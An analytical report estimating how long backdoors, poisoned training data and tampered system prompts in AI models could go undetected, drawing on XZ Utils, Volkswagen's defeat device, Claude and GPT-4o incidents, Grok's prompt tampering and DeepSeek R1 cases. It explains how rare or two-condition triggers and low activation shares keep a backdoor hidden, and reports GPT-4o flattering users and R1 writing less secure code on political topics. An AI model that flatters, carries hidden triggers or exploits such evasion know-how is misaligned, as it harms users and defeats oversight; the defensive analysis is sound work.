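**XZ Utils** is a free set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes a contributor calling themselves Jia Tan, who submitted a first, harmless improvement on 29 October 2021. Over the next two years Jia Tan did useful work and gained control of releases, helped by apparently invented people who complained that the existing maintainer was too slow. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other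 people's machines.

The backdoor in XZ Utils went undetected for 33 days. On 4 March 2024, users of Red Hat's versions of Linux began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan, the maintainer who had planted the backdoor, published a false explanation, then altered the backdoor to stop the errors and released a new version on 9 March. Andres Freund, a developer who was not a security researcher, discovered the backdoor on 28 March.

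Freund's public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), reports that a failed remote login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *A backdoor in xz* (2024), a comment posted as andresfreund, he explained that he noticed the problem while running speed tests, not while logging in. He wanted the machine to be quiet for the tests, but failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processing power. He then remembered an odd Valgrind message from a few weeks before. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

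In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that if detection took so much luck, similar operations have probably succeeded in the past. His reasoning is sound if the chance of catching this backdoor really was low, but one case can't establish that. Freund was certainly unlikely to find it on that particular day. It was much more likely that some developer would eventually look into the slowdown, because the backdoored releases were mostly in test versions of Linux, which exist so that people can find faults in them.

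The XZ Utils case also weakens the inference that a patient attacker will go unnoticed for long. Jia Tan spent more than two years preparing the backdoor and had about a month to use it, if they used it at all. A malfunction exposed the backdoor, and altered weights would be unlikely to give that sign either.

**Volkswagen.** The company installed the mechanism in its own cars, so the case falls outside this report's definition of tampering, but it is the closest of the three to a backdoored model because the cars behaved well when tested. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 and found that they could not both meet the limits on nitrogen oxides and make a car that enough people wanted. They wrote software that recognised the official test,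 which follows a published sequence of speeds on a set of rollers. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Signs appeared around 2012, when parts began to fail in some cars and the engineers suspected that the clean mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. Managers told them to keep hiding the software. In 2014 the engineers refined the software so that it also used the steering wheel angle to tell a test from a real drive.

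The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that advises regulators, discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions while trying to show that diesel cars were clean. The ICCT's John German described the project in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*. The group expected American diesels to perform well under the country's strict rules and hoped to use the result to influence the European market. It worked with West Virginia University to measure emissions on real roads. They chose cars based partly on what they could rent, and could not test a Mercedes-Benz because the agency had sold it. Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount in ordinary driving.

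Although the cars were chosen by chance, a road test of almost any affected car would have shown the discrepancy. The official tests could have continued for decades without finding anything, because the software detected them. Claims Journal's *West Virginia University That Exposed VW Emission Scheme Did it Before* (2015) attributes the scheme's seven years of success to regulators almost always testing cars in laboratories.

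The discrepancy alone did not prove intent, and for over 18 months after the study, Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but when the California Air Resources Board (CARB) retested some of them in May 2015, their emissions were still too high and they still had the cheating software. According to Claims Journal, Volkswagen admitted the truth only when CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

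More discoveries followed quickly once people knew what to look for. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced screening for such software a week after its first formal notice in September 2015. By 19 November Volkswagen had told the EPA that its larger American diesel engines had contained a similar device since 2009. *How They Did It* describes how researchers then ran automatic tests on about 900 saved copies of the software from cars' control units and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a second kind of device in cars made by Fiat Chrysler.

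This is good evidence that a saved copy is worth having, but the researchers were searching for known devices in code that an expert can read. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way.

### What the three cases imply for models

In both software cases, most of the time passed after somebody had seen a sign. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic less than three months after the first infected updates, but the attack went unrecognized for more than six months after that. With XZ Utils, 24 of the 33 days came after the first memory errors. The investigators had no reason to connect these signs with a planted mechanism, whereas the analogy is mainly about how many signs a tampered model gives off. Tampering may well be harder to recognize in a model, because even an untampered model gives strange answers, so a strange answer is weaker evidence of an attack than unexplained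 traffic to an unknown server.

Having many users helped detection less than one might expect. The SolarWinds compromise affected thousands of customers, many with security staff, but a single customer with unusual expertise uncovered it. Hundreds of thousands of people drove the Volkswagens, but they couldn't see the nitrogen oxides. A large number of users does help expose harm that ordinary people can perceive, but detecting other harm depends on whether anyone measures it outside the official tests.

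Of the three giveaways, only Volkswagen's, a difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, would carry over to a model whose weights someone had altered. It also took by far the longest to discover. The company's dishonesty caused part of the delay, and an honest AI company would have helped investigators. But even without the 18 months of obstruction, the delay was more than five years, during which outsiders had not published a suitable measurement.

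The three cases show that a planted mechanism can stay hidden for anywhere from a month to several years, and that the attacker's skill explains only some of the difference. Averaging them would not give a sound estimate, because they leave out mechanisms that nobody has found yet.

### When replacing the model ends the exposure

Unlike most of a company's network, a model has a limited working life. If a company withdraws a version after six months, a backdoor in that version can affect its users for six months at most, even if no one notices it. A backdoor in a set of weights can't move by itself, whereas network intruders can outlast the replacement of any single machine by moving to another.

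Retiring a tampered model limits exposure to it, but may also make the tampering less likely to be discovered, because the model no longer has users to notice odd behaviour and engineers have little reason to study it. Suppose five tampered models would take 30, 90, 200, 400 and 900 days to detect, and each is retired after 180 days. If nobody examines the retired models, the record will contain only the first two cases, and frequent replacement will have made tampering look easier to catch than it is, with a median of 60 days instead of 200.

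Replacing a compromised model helps only if the new model is clean. Volkswagen released new cars every year, and each year's cars contained the emissions-cheating software. The SolarWinds attackers put their code in the system that built Orion releases, so they didn't have to break into each release separately. Similarly, a new AI model can be compromised if its developer reuses poisoned training data or collects poisoned text from a public website again.

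A successor model may not inherit the backdoor. Banerjee notes that poison in pre-training data enters early, so several later stages of training could remove it, and the developer's filters may have improved by the next run. If each successor inherits the backdoor with probability *p*, and nobody notices it, it lasts an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations, counting the first. With a new model every six months, the average exposure is six months if *p* is zero, a year if it is 0.5 and five years if it is 0.9.

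Developers increasingly train new models on synthetic data, meaning text that an existing model has written. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could also pass a secret loyalty to its successors this way. Filtering the data might not stop this. In an experiment Banerjee describes, researchers told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them.

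This effect, called subliminal learning, works only if both models derive from the same base model, meaning the model as it stands after pre-training. A developer who builds the successor on a new base would avoid it, but would still face the more ordinary risk that the old model's text contains openly harmful examples. Banerjee imagines an infection that lasts across generations, but presents this as a quick thought that needs more testing.

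Changes elsewhere in a system can also disable a backdoor by accident. Five days after the first backdoored version of XZ Utils came out, a developer working on another part of Linux proposed removing the link through which the backdoor would have reached the login program. The developer only wanted to reduce the number of components. Other developers accepted the change on 5 March, and the timeline suggests that Jia Tan was by then rushing to get the backdoor into use before the change took effect. A model's owner could also disable a backdoor by accident, for example by rewriting a system prompt that happened to contain the trigger, and would probably never find out.

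### The nine-month scenario

Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical story in which an AI company discovers after nine months that its coding agent was compromised. The figure happens to match the time from SolarWinds' first infected updates to their discovery, but the story is not evidence of how long a real compromise would go unnoticed. It also leaves out how the company's researchers made the discovery, which readers would need to know to judge whether nine months is realistic.

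Banerjee had questioned the plot in the separate essay, published before the joint study. In the story, the agent writes exploitable bugs when it detects signs of American software, but rarely enough that they pass for the usual errors in AI-written code. Such a broad trigger would come up very often, and Banerjee thinks it quite plausible that someone would have found the backdoor in testing before release. Banerjee worries more about an obscure trigger phrase, which the attackers could insert into code they already had access to. Such a backdoor could last much longer than nine months, although it would affect far fewer programs.

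The scenario is more useful for understanding what happens after discovery. Every program the agent worked on during the nine months becomes suspect, and nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. Withdrawing the agent would stop it from writing more code, but the programs already in banks and government agencies would keep running until somebody checked or replaced them.

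## Recorded cases of altered models and poisoned data

The recorded cases have known dates, but few involve an attacker. In most of the well-documented ones, a company changed its own model or the software around it, accidentally made the answers worse, and later explained what had happened. These accidents still help in judging how long tampering might last, because the people who noticed them saw odd answers without knowing the cause, as someone facing a tampered model would.

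| What changed | Reached users | First outside complaint | Owner recognised the cause | Who noticed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset | 2022 | December 2023 | December 2023 | A Stanford researcher | Accident |
| Jailbreak text in DeepSeek R1's training data | January 2025 | January 2025 | Unknown | The person who had published the text | Probable poisoning, intent unclear |
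| DeepSeek R1 writes less secure code on some political topics | January 2025 | November 2025 | Unknown | A security company | Probably an accident |
| GPT-4o update makes ChatGPT flatter its users | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | Users and OpenAI | Accident |
| Grok's system prompt | 14 May 2025 | Same day | By 15 May | Users | Unauthorised change, apparently by an insider |
| Three faults in the servers that run Claude | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 2 to 12 September | Users | Accident |
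| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Early March | By 20 April | Users | Accident |

### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

The best-documented case is Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which had three overlapping faults in the summer of 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for a version called Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming option that could take in much longer texts. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Sam McAllister, 2025), some users complained in early August, but their complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

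Two more faults had appeared by then. On 25 August a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips made the model occasionally pick words that should almost never appear. People who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code it wrote had syntax errors.

The third fault, which began on 25 or 26 August, was harder to trace. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing among the most likely ones. Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find these words faster, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) sometimes made the method drop the most likely word. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a smaller problem had hidden the bug until they removed it on 26 August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

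Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their load sent many more requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong machine. Engineers fixed the second fault on 2 September and the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), still listed only two bugs on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic wrote in the log that engineers had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

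For 24 days the routing fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and Anthropic did not find it. A load change on 29 August increased that share, and Anthropic found the fault within six days. To illustrate why the share matters, suppose that 2% of correctly routed answers and all misrouted ones disappoint users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the share of disappointing answers rises from 2% to 2.8%, which could pass for normal variation. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to nearly 18%, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would keep the share of affected requests near the lower level.

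Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements throughout, but none detected the decline that users described. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a correct answer. The evaluations also didn't run continuously on the live systems, where the routing fault was.

The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different customers. The routing fault reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service and fewer than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users could get bad answers repeatedly while others got none. The compiler bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. When complaints jumped on 29 August,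 nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load change, which had seemed routine.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when Anthropic's engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Engineers could therefore know that many people were unhappy without being able to read the conversations that had made them unhappy. I think these rules are good, but they would help hide an attacker's work as well as protect users.

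Outsiders had noticed the change but could not explain it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes developers sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August. It also describes speculation that Anthropic was limiting quality or had quietly swapped its models, but both guesses were wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a complaint the programmer Mike Hearn made after the postmortem. He said that Anthropic seemed to have no proper unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time, and that it planned simply to rely more on general evaluations. This is a fair objection to how Anthropic handled the compiler bug, which was a fault in one identifiable operation.

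None of the three bugs altered Claude's weights, so comparing them with an approved copy would have found nothing wrong. Deliberate tampering with the same servers could have taken longer to trace, because an attacker's change may not appear in the records of recent changes that an owner would check when looking for a bug.

### A similar episode in 2026

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Less than six months later, users again began to report, correctly, that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

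On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude's default amount of reasoning to cut long delays, and told users about the change. It reversed the decision on 7 April after many of them objected. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. For 15 days, a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasons for what it was doing and repeated itself. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its answers short. This made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

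The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the system prompt line, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The line lasted four days, which makes detection look faster than it was, because engineers were already looking for the cause of earlier complaints.

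Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. It rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with them, and told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes in full. In both years, the company needed weeks and substantial help from its customers to find the problem, even though it had strong reasons to find it and no attacker was working against it.

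### Two changes that came to light within days

OpenAI took only three days to recognise a fault in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

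The speed is unsurprising, since the change affected the tone of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before release. The company released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. Its release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI also thinks that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed to the problem. User feedback is therefore a poor way to detect faults that people enjoy, and an attacker who wanted to influence opinion could exploit this.

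The only clear case of tampering in the table was discovered even faster. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. A baseball podcast's account got such an answer when it asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

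xAI announced the cause the following evening, less than two days after the change. Its statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), said that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised measures to stop its employees from modifying the prompt in this way, which suggests an insider.

The May tampering with Grok was among the easiest kinds to notice, because it affected unrelated conversations in public and anyone with access to the prompt could read the change. Even so, it was the second incident in three months that xAI blamed on an unauthorised change, after one in February (The Decoder, 2025). After finding the May change, xAI did not make clear whether it had also caused Grok to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

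### The jailbreak text in DeepSeek R1

The best-known case of apparent data poisoning involves DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. A jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. That month, Pliny found that R1 would drop its restrictions in response to a request that mentioned Pliny's work, even when the model had no internet access.

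Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded in *Poison in the Pipeline* that R1 must have learned this from the repository. Figueroa publicly called it data poisoning on 29 January, so discovery took less than a month. Their article also mentions a prediction, made in an online discussion in July 2024, that planted text would take about six months to reach a newly trained model. People often quote this figure as the time that poisoned data stays hidden, but most of those six months would pass before deployment.

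The evidence is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suggest when they describe the episode as a successful backdoor by one person acting alone. R1 could have learned about Pliny from the many other people who write about jailbreaks, or its restrictions could have been easy to bypass. A better test would have put an invented name into the same request, but Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator describe no such comparison. It is also unclear whether Pliny published the collection to poison anything, since an obvious reason to publish jailbreaks is to share them with other people.

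If this was poisoning, Pliny, who found it, had written the text and knew what to ask. An ordinary user would have had to use nearly the same wording by chance. The few weeks before Pliny found it are therefore a poor guide to how long the behaviour would have lasted if Pliny had kept quiet.

### What collected web data can contain

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images, each paired with text, that the German non-profit LAION compiled from web pages and released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It was not until December 2023 that a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Nobody is known to have added those links to change a model, so this was contamination rather than tampering, but it shows how long harmful material can remain in a dataset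 that anyone can inspect.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for child sexual abuse images mainly by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and by looking for pictures similar to the matches. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed cases were about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset. No one would find them by browsing, and few people have access to the fingerprints of known abuse images.

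LAION had filtered the data for abuse images before releasing it, and its leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse material in their datasets as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. LAION took the dataset down on 19 December (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the finding from a journalist one day before publication, although the Stanford team had known for weeks or months (LAION, 2024). By LAION's count, up to 2,236 links may have led to abuse images, but many were probably dead by then.

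The repair depended partly on luck. In early 2023, LAION had calculated fingerprints for all the images in the dataset in response to research on how attackers could poison it by replacing the pictures behind the links. LAION later used the fingerprints to find the abuse images without anyone opening them. Withdrawing the list did not affect copies that others had downloaded or models already trained on the dataset.

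People have also deliberately tried to influence training data, though it is much less certain whether this works. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles, almost certainly in the hope of shaping the output of language models. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which LAION-5B was also drawn, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, concludes from this and other findings that propaganda has already compromised training data.

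The conclusion goes further than the evidence. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, could complete an article from its first sentence. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. This shows that the article was in the training data, but RT wrote it for human readers, and a model can memorise a text without its other answers reflecting the text's views. The model could not do the same for another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so inclusion in that archive does not ensure that a model learns the material.

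DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda pages because most of them appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends, and few large models are available in a form that suits the test. Researchers can therefore watch the suspect text accumulate for a year or more and still not know whether any newer model was trained on it.

### How long Wikipedia hoaxes survive

Wikipedia provides a large number of deliberate falsehoods with exact dates, which the AI cases lack. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had deleted as hoaxes. Volunteers check nearly every new article, 80% of them within an hour of creation. The researchers measured the time from this first check until an editor marked the article as a possible hoax.

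| Time since the first check | Share of hoaxes already flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | About 99% |

Almost all the detection happened during the volunteers' first check. The median hoax lasted under an hour, but one that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Tests before a model's release may similarly stop most crude tampering, but their record is weak evidence of how quickly anyone finds the rest.

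*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) describes earlier research as showing that many hoaxes go undetected for long periods. The table is consistent with this, because the 4% of its 21,218 articles that lasted more than a month amount to about 850 articles.

Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to be caught slightly sooner, but 24 of them had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them. In an experiment, people who saw a hoax next to a genuine article, and could not look anything up, picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer program scored 86% on the same pairs by using information that readers don't normally see, such as the author's previous edits and how often other articles mentioned the subject. It scored 47% when it had only the look of the article to go on.

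Kumar and colleagues then ran their program on the rest of Wikipedia and found hoaxes that were still online. One, about an invented popcorn entrepreneur, had lasted 6 years and 11 months. The table above omits such cases because of right truncation. Another hoax, about an invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, lasted 9 years and 9 months, IOL reported, and at least one non-fiction book listed the god as real.

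Poisoned training data probably goes unnoticed for longer than Wikipedia's figures suggest. Volunteers look at almost every new Wikipedia article, but no developer has people read billions of web pages. Planted text also need not be false, or even seem strange to a human reader. However, most Wikipedia hoaxes never affect a model's behaviour, and unnoticed text in a dataset is not a problem for the model's users until it does.

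### Malicious files and hidden behaviour

Attackers can upload models to model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face where people share models. One kind of malicious upload uses a file format that can carry ordinary program code, which runs as soon as somebody loads the model. The attacker wants control of the computer and may not care whether the model works. The resulting intrusion leaves the usual traces, so dwell times from other intrusions are a reasonable guide to how long it lasts.

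A backdoor in a model's weights contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to find, so the number of malicious files a hub removes is a poor measure of how many of its models contain backdoors.

The closest known example of behaviour that depends on a trigger in a widely used model also involves DeepSeek R1. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant description of the customer. Without a description, 19% of answers had security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) also reports significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

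The Tibet figure alone is not very strong evidence. It comes from 250 answers, and CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of descriptions, so one or two gaps of eight percentage points could have arisen by chance. The better evidence is that several topics sensitive to the Chinese government had the same effect. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, with no outside filter and sometimes after planning the whole answer.

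CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line may have led it to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that this association carried over into its code. If so, the insecure code was an accident. CrowdStrike's report still came about ten months after the model's release, although anyone could download the weights and test them. A programmer in Tibet who received one insecure answer could not have seen the pattern, because R1 wrote insecure code fairly often for everybody.

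### Why a short list proves little

No case here is a proven, deliberate backdoor in a widely used model. The jailbreak text in R1 comes closest, but the evidence is circumstantial. The lack of a proven case is more reassuring the more likely it is that someone would have found such a backdoor. If 20 widely used models each contained a backdoor with a 5% chance of having been discovered by now, there would be a 36% chance that nobody had found any of them. With a 50% chance of discovery for each, that would fall to about one in a million.

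The known cases suggest that the lower figure is more realistic for well-hidden tampering. In most of them, either many people could see the symptoms or a researcher had a specific suspicion and the means to test it. CrowdStrike sent R1 more than 30,000 requests and chose political topics because it expected to find something there. Thiel had fingerprints of known images. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger gives researchers no such starting point. Planting one may also take little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough for models of various sizes, and LAION's 1,008 confirmed links went unreported for more than a year.

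Owners also decide how much to publish. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed the detail in Anthropic's first postmortem, in which the company said it did not usually share so much. A company that found tampering before its users did could remove it and say nothing, particularly if it feared lawsuits or complaints.

There may have been few attacks to find, but some could already be listed in the table as accidents. Anthropic's engineers removed the December 2024 workaround because they thought they no longer needed it, and there is no reason to doubt this. However, a saboteur could have made the same change on purpose and given the same explanation.

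## How rare triggers delay discovery

Whoever plants a backdoor roughly decides how often other people will trigger it by accident. If accidental triggering is very rare, the backdoor can survive for years in a busy service even if nobody is careless. How long it survives depends mainly on four numbers, which nobody knows for a real backdoor, but plausible values give a sense of the range.

### The expected wait for a report

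Suppose a model answers *N* queries a day and a share *p* of them contain the trigger, so the backdoor activates *N* × *p* times a day. Let *r* be the chance that somebody recognises an activation as wrong and reports it, and *a* the chance that the owner acts on a report. The owner then acts on *N* × *p* × *r* × *a* reports a day. When events happen at a steady average rate, the mean wait for the first one is 1 divided by that rate:

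mean wait in days = 1 / (*N* × *p* × *r* × *a*)

In a service with 100 million queries a day, a trigger that appears in one query in 10 million activates the backdoor ten times a day. If people report one activation in 1,000, the mean wait for the first report is 100 days. If the owner acts on one report in ten, the mean wait for action is 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

A compromised model is discovered when someone recognises the tampering. Here that could take as little as 100 days on average, if the first person to report a bad answer understands what they have seen. Most people will probably take a bad answer for an ordinary mistake, and if they report it as one, the tampering will stay undiscovered until the owner investigates.

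Individual waits vary a lot around the mean. With a mean of 100 days, half of such backdoors would draw a report within 69 days, but one in 20 would go unreported for more than 300 days. With a mean of 1,000 days, there is a 69% chance that the owner does nothing in the first year. If the owner retires the model after 180 days, there is only about a one in six chance that the owner acts before then.

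The largest services have far more traffic than this example. People were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At 2.5 billion queries a day, the 1,000-day wait falls to 40 days.

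The average number of activations before discovery doesn't depend on traffic or on how rare the trigger is. It takes 1/*r* activations to produce a report, which is 1,000 in this example, and 10,000 to make the owner act, whether they are spread over three years or a month. A rare trigger therefore gives the attacker more time but not more uses. This limit offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one success, because a single activation has a 99.9% chance of going unreported.

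### How many people report a bad answer

The least certain of the four numbers is probably *r*. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 software developers at Google and an internal coding assistant. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, although about 7% of turns were messages that sounded unhappy with the previous answer. Even a thumbs-down is not a report of tampering. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research that found such feedback noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer, so the owner learns that somebody disliked an answer but not why.

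Medicine has better data on how often people report harm. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review in which as many as 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. These patients had unmistakable symptoms, trained observers and a dedicated place to send reports. Chatbot users who receive a slightly flawed program have none of these, so one report per 1,000 activations is not an especially pessimistic guess. That rate may well be too low for a backdoor that produces insults or nonsense. If people reported 4% of activations, the mean wait for the first report would fall from 100 days to 2.5 days.

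### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that each activation has an independent chance of producing a report. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

Using an average value of *r* understates the mean time to a report, because some backdoors have more visible effects than others. Suppose people report 19 in 10,000 activations of the more visible half of backdoors, but only 1 in 10,000 activations of the subtler half. The average is still one in 1,000. The visible ones draw a report after 53 days on average and the subtle ones after 1,000, so the mean across all of them is 526 days, compared with the 100 days calculated from the average *r*.

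Activations may also all happen in the same place. If all ten a day occur inside one company whose programmers assume the flaws are their own mistakes, the next thousand activations will probably go unreported too.

Reports can reinforce one another, which usually shortens the wait. When developers shared examples of Claude's poor answers in 2025, other users had a reason to recheck answers they had dismissed. An owner may also ignore complaints until ten have accumulated. In the example, the mean wait would still be 1,000 days, but the owner would have only about a 0.1% chance of acting within 300 days, compared with 26% if it acted on one report in ten at random.

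The attacker can also stop using the backdoor. One who stops after ten days, at ten activations a day, has a 90% chance of never causing a report, so the mean wait for the first report has little meaning.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the formula to four kinds of tampering in the same service, with the owner acting on one report in ten. The inputs are invented.

| Kind of tampering | Altered answers a day | Chance that someone reports one | Mean wait for a report | Mean wait for action |
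|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is a common phrase, in 1 query in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| Trigger is one organisation's name, in 1 query in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Trigger is a random string known only to the attacker | As many as the attacker wants | Close to zero | No useful figure | No useful figure |
| Slight bias with no trigger, adding 1 insecure program per 100 | 100,000 | Close to zero | No useful figure | No useful figure |

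A backdoor triggered by a common phrase would probably be discovered during testing, and even more probably within a day of public use. If the phrase appears in about one in 10,000 ordinary queries, a developer who tries 10,000 queries before release has a 63% chance of using it at least once.

A trigger that is one organisation's name is much harder to come across by accident, but the organisation can easily test for it by putting its name into every test query. CrowdStrike did something similar when it tested DeepSeek R1, as the 121 descriptions it used included CrowdStrike itself and several other named companies.

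A backdoor is harder to discover if it needs two conditions at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that activates only when the model is working on American code and sees a particular company or government name, which would keep it dormant in the developer's own tests. A tester with 1,000 candidates for each condition could check them one at a time with 2,000 tests, but would need a million tests to check every pair.

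### What clean tests rule out

Suppose testers try 10,000 ordinary queries and see nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad answers is *q*, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − *q*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3 in 10,000. More generally, after *n* clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

If 10,000 tests produce no activations, the 95% upper limit on the activation rate is 0.03%. At 100 million queries a day, the backdoor could still activate up to 30,000 times a day within that limit. Lowering the limit to one query in 10 million would take 30 million clean tests.

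Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects not seen in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medical journals back to 1975, and warns that it can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. The figure of 30,000 is likewise an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters at least as much when testing models. If testers recognise only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 0.06%, or 60,000 activations a day.

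Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. To forecast risk at a larger scale from a small test, they measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse tests.

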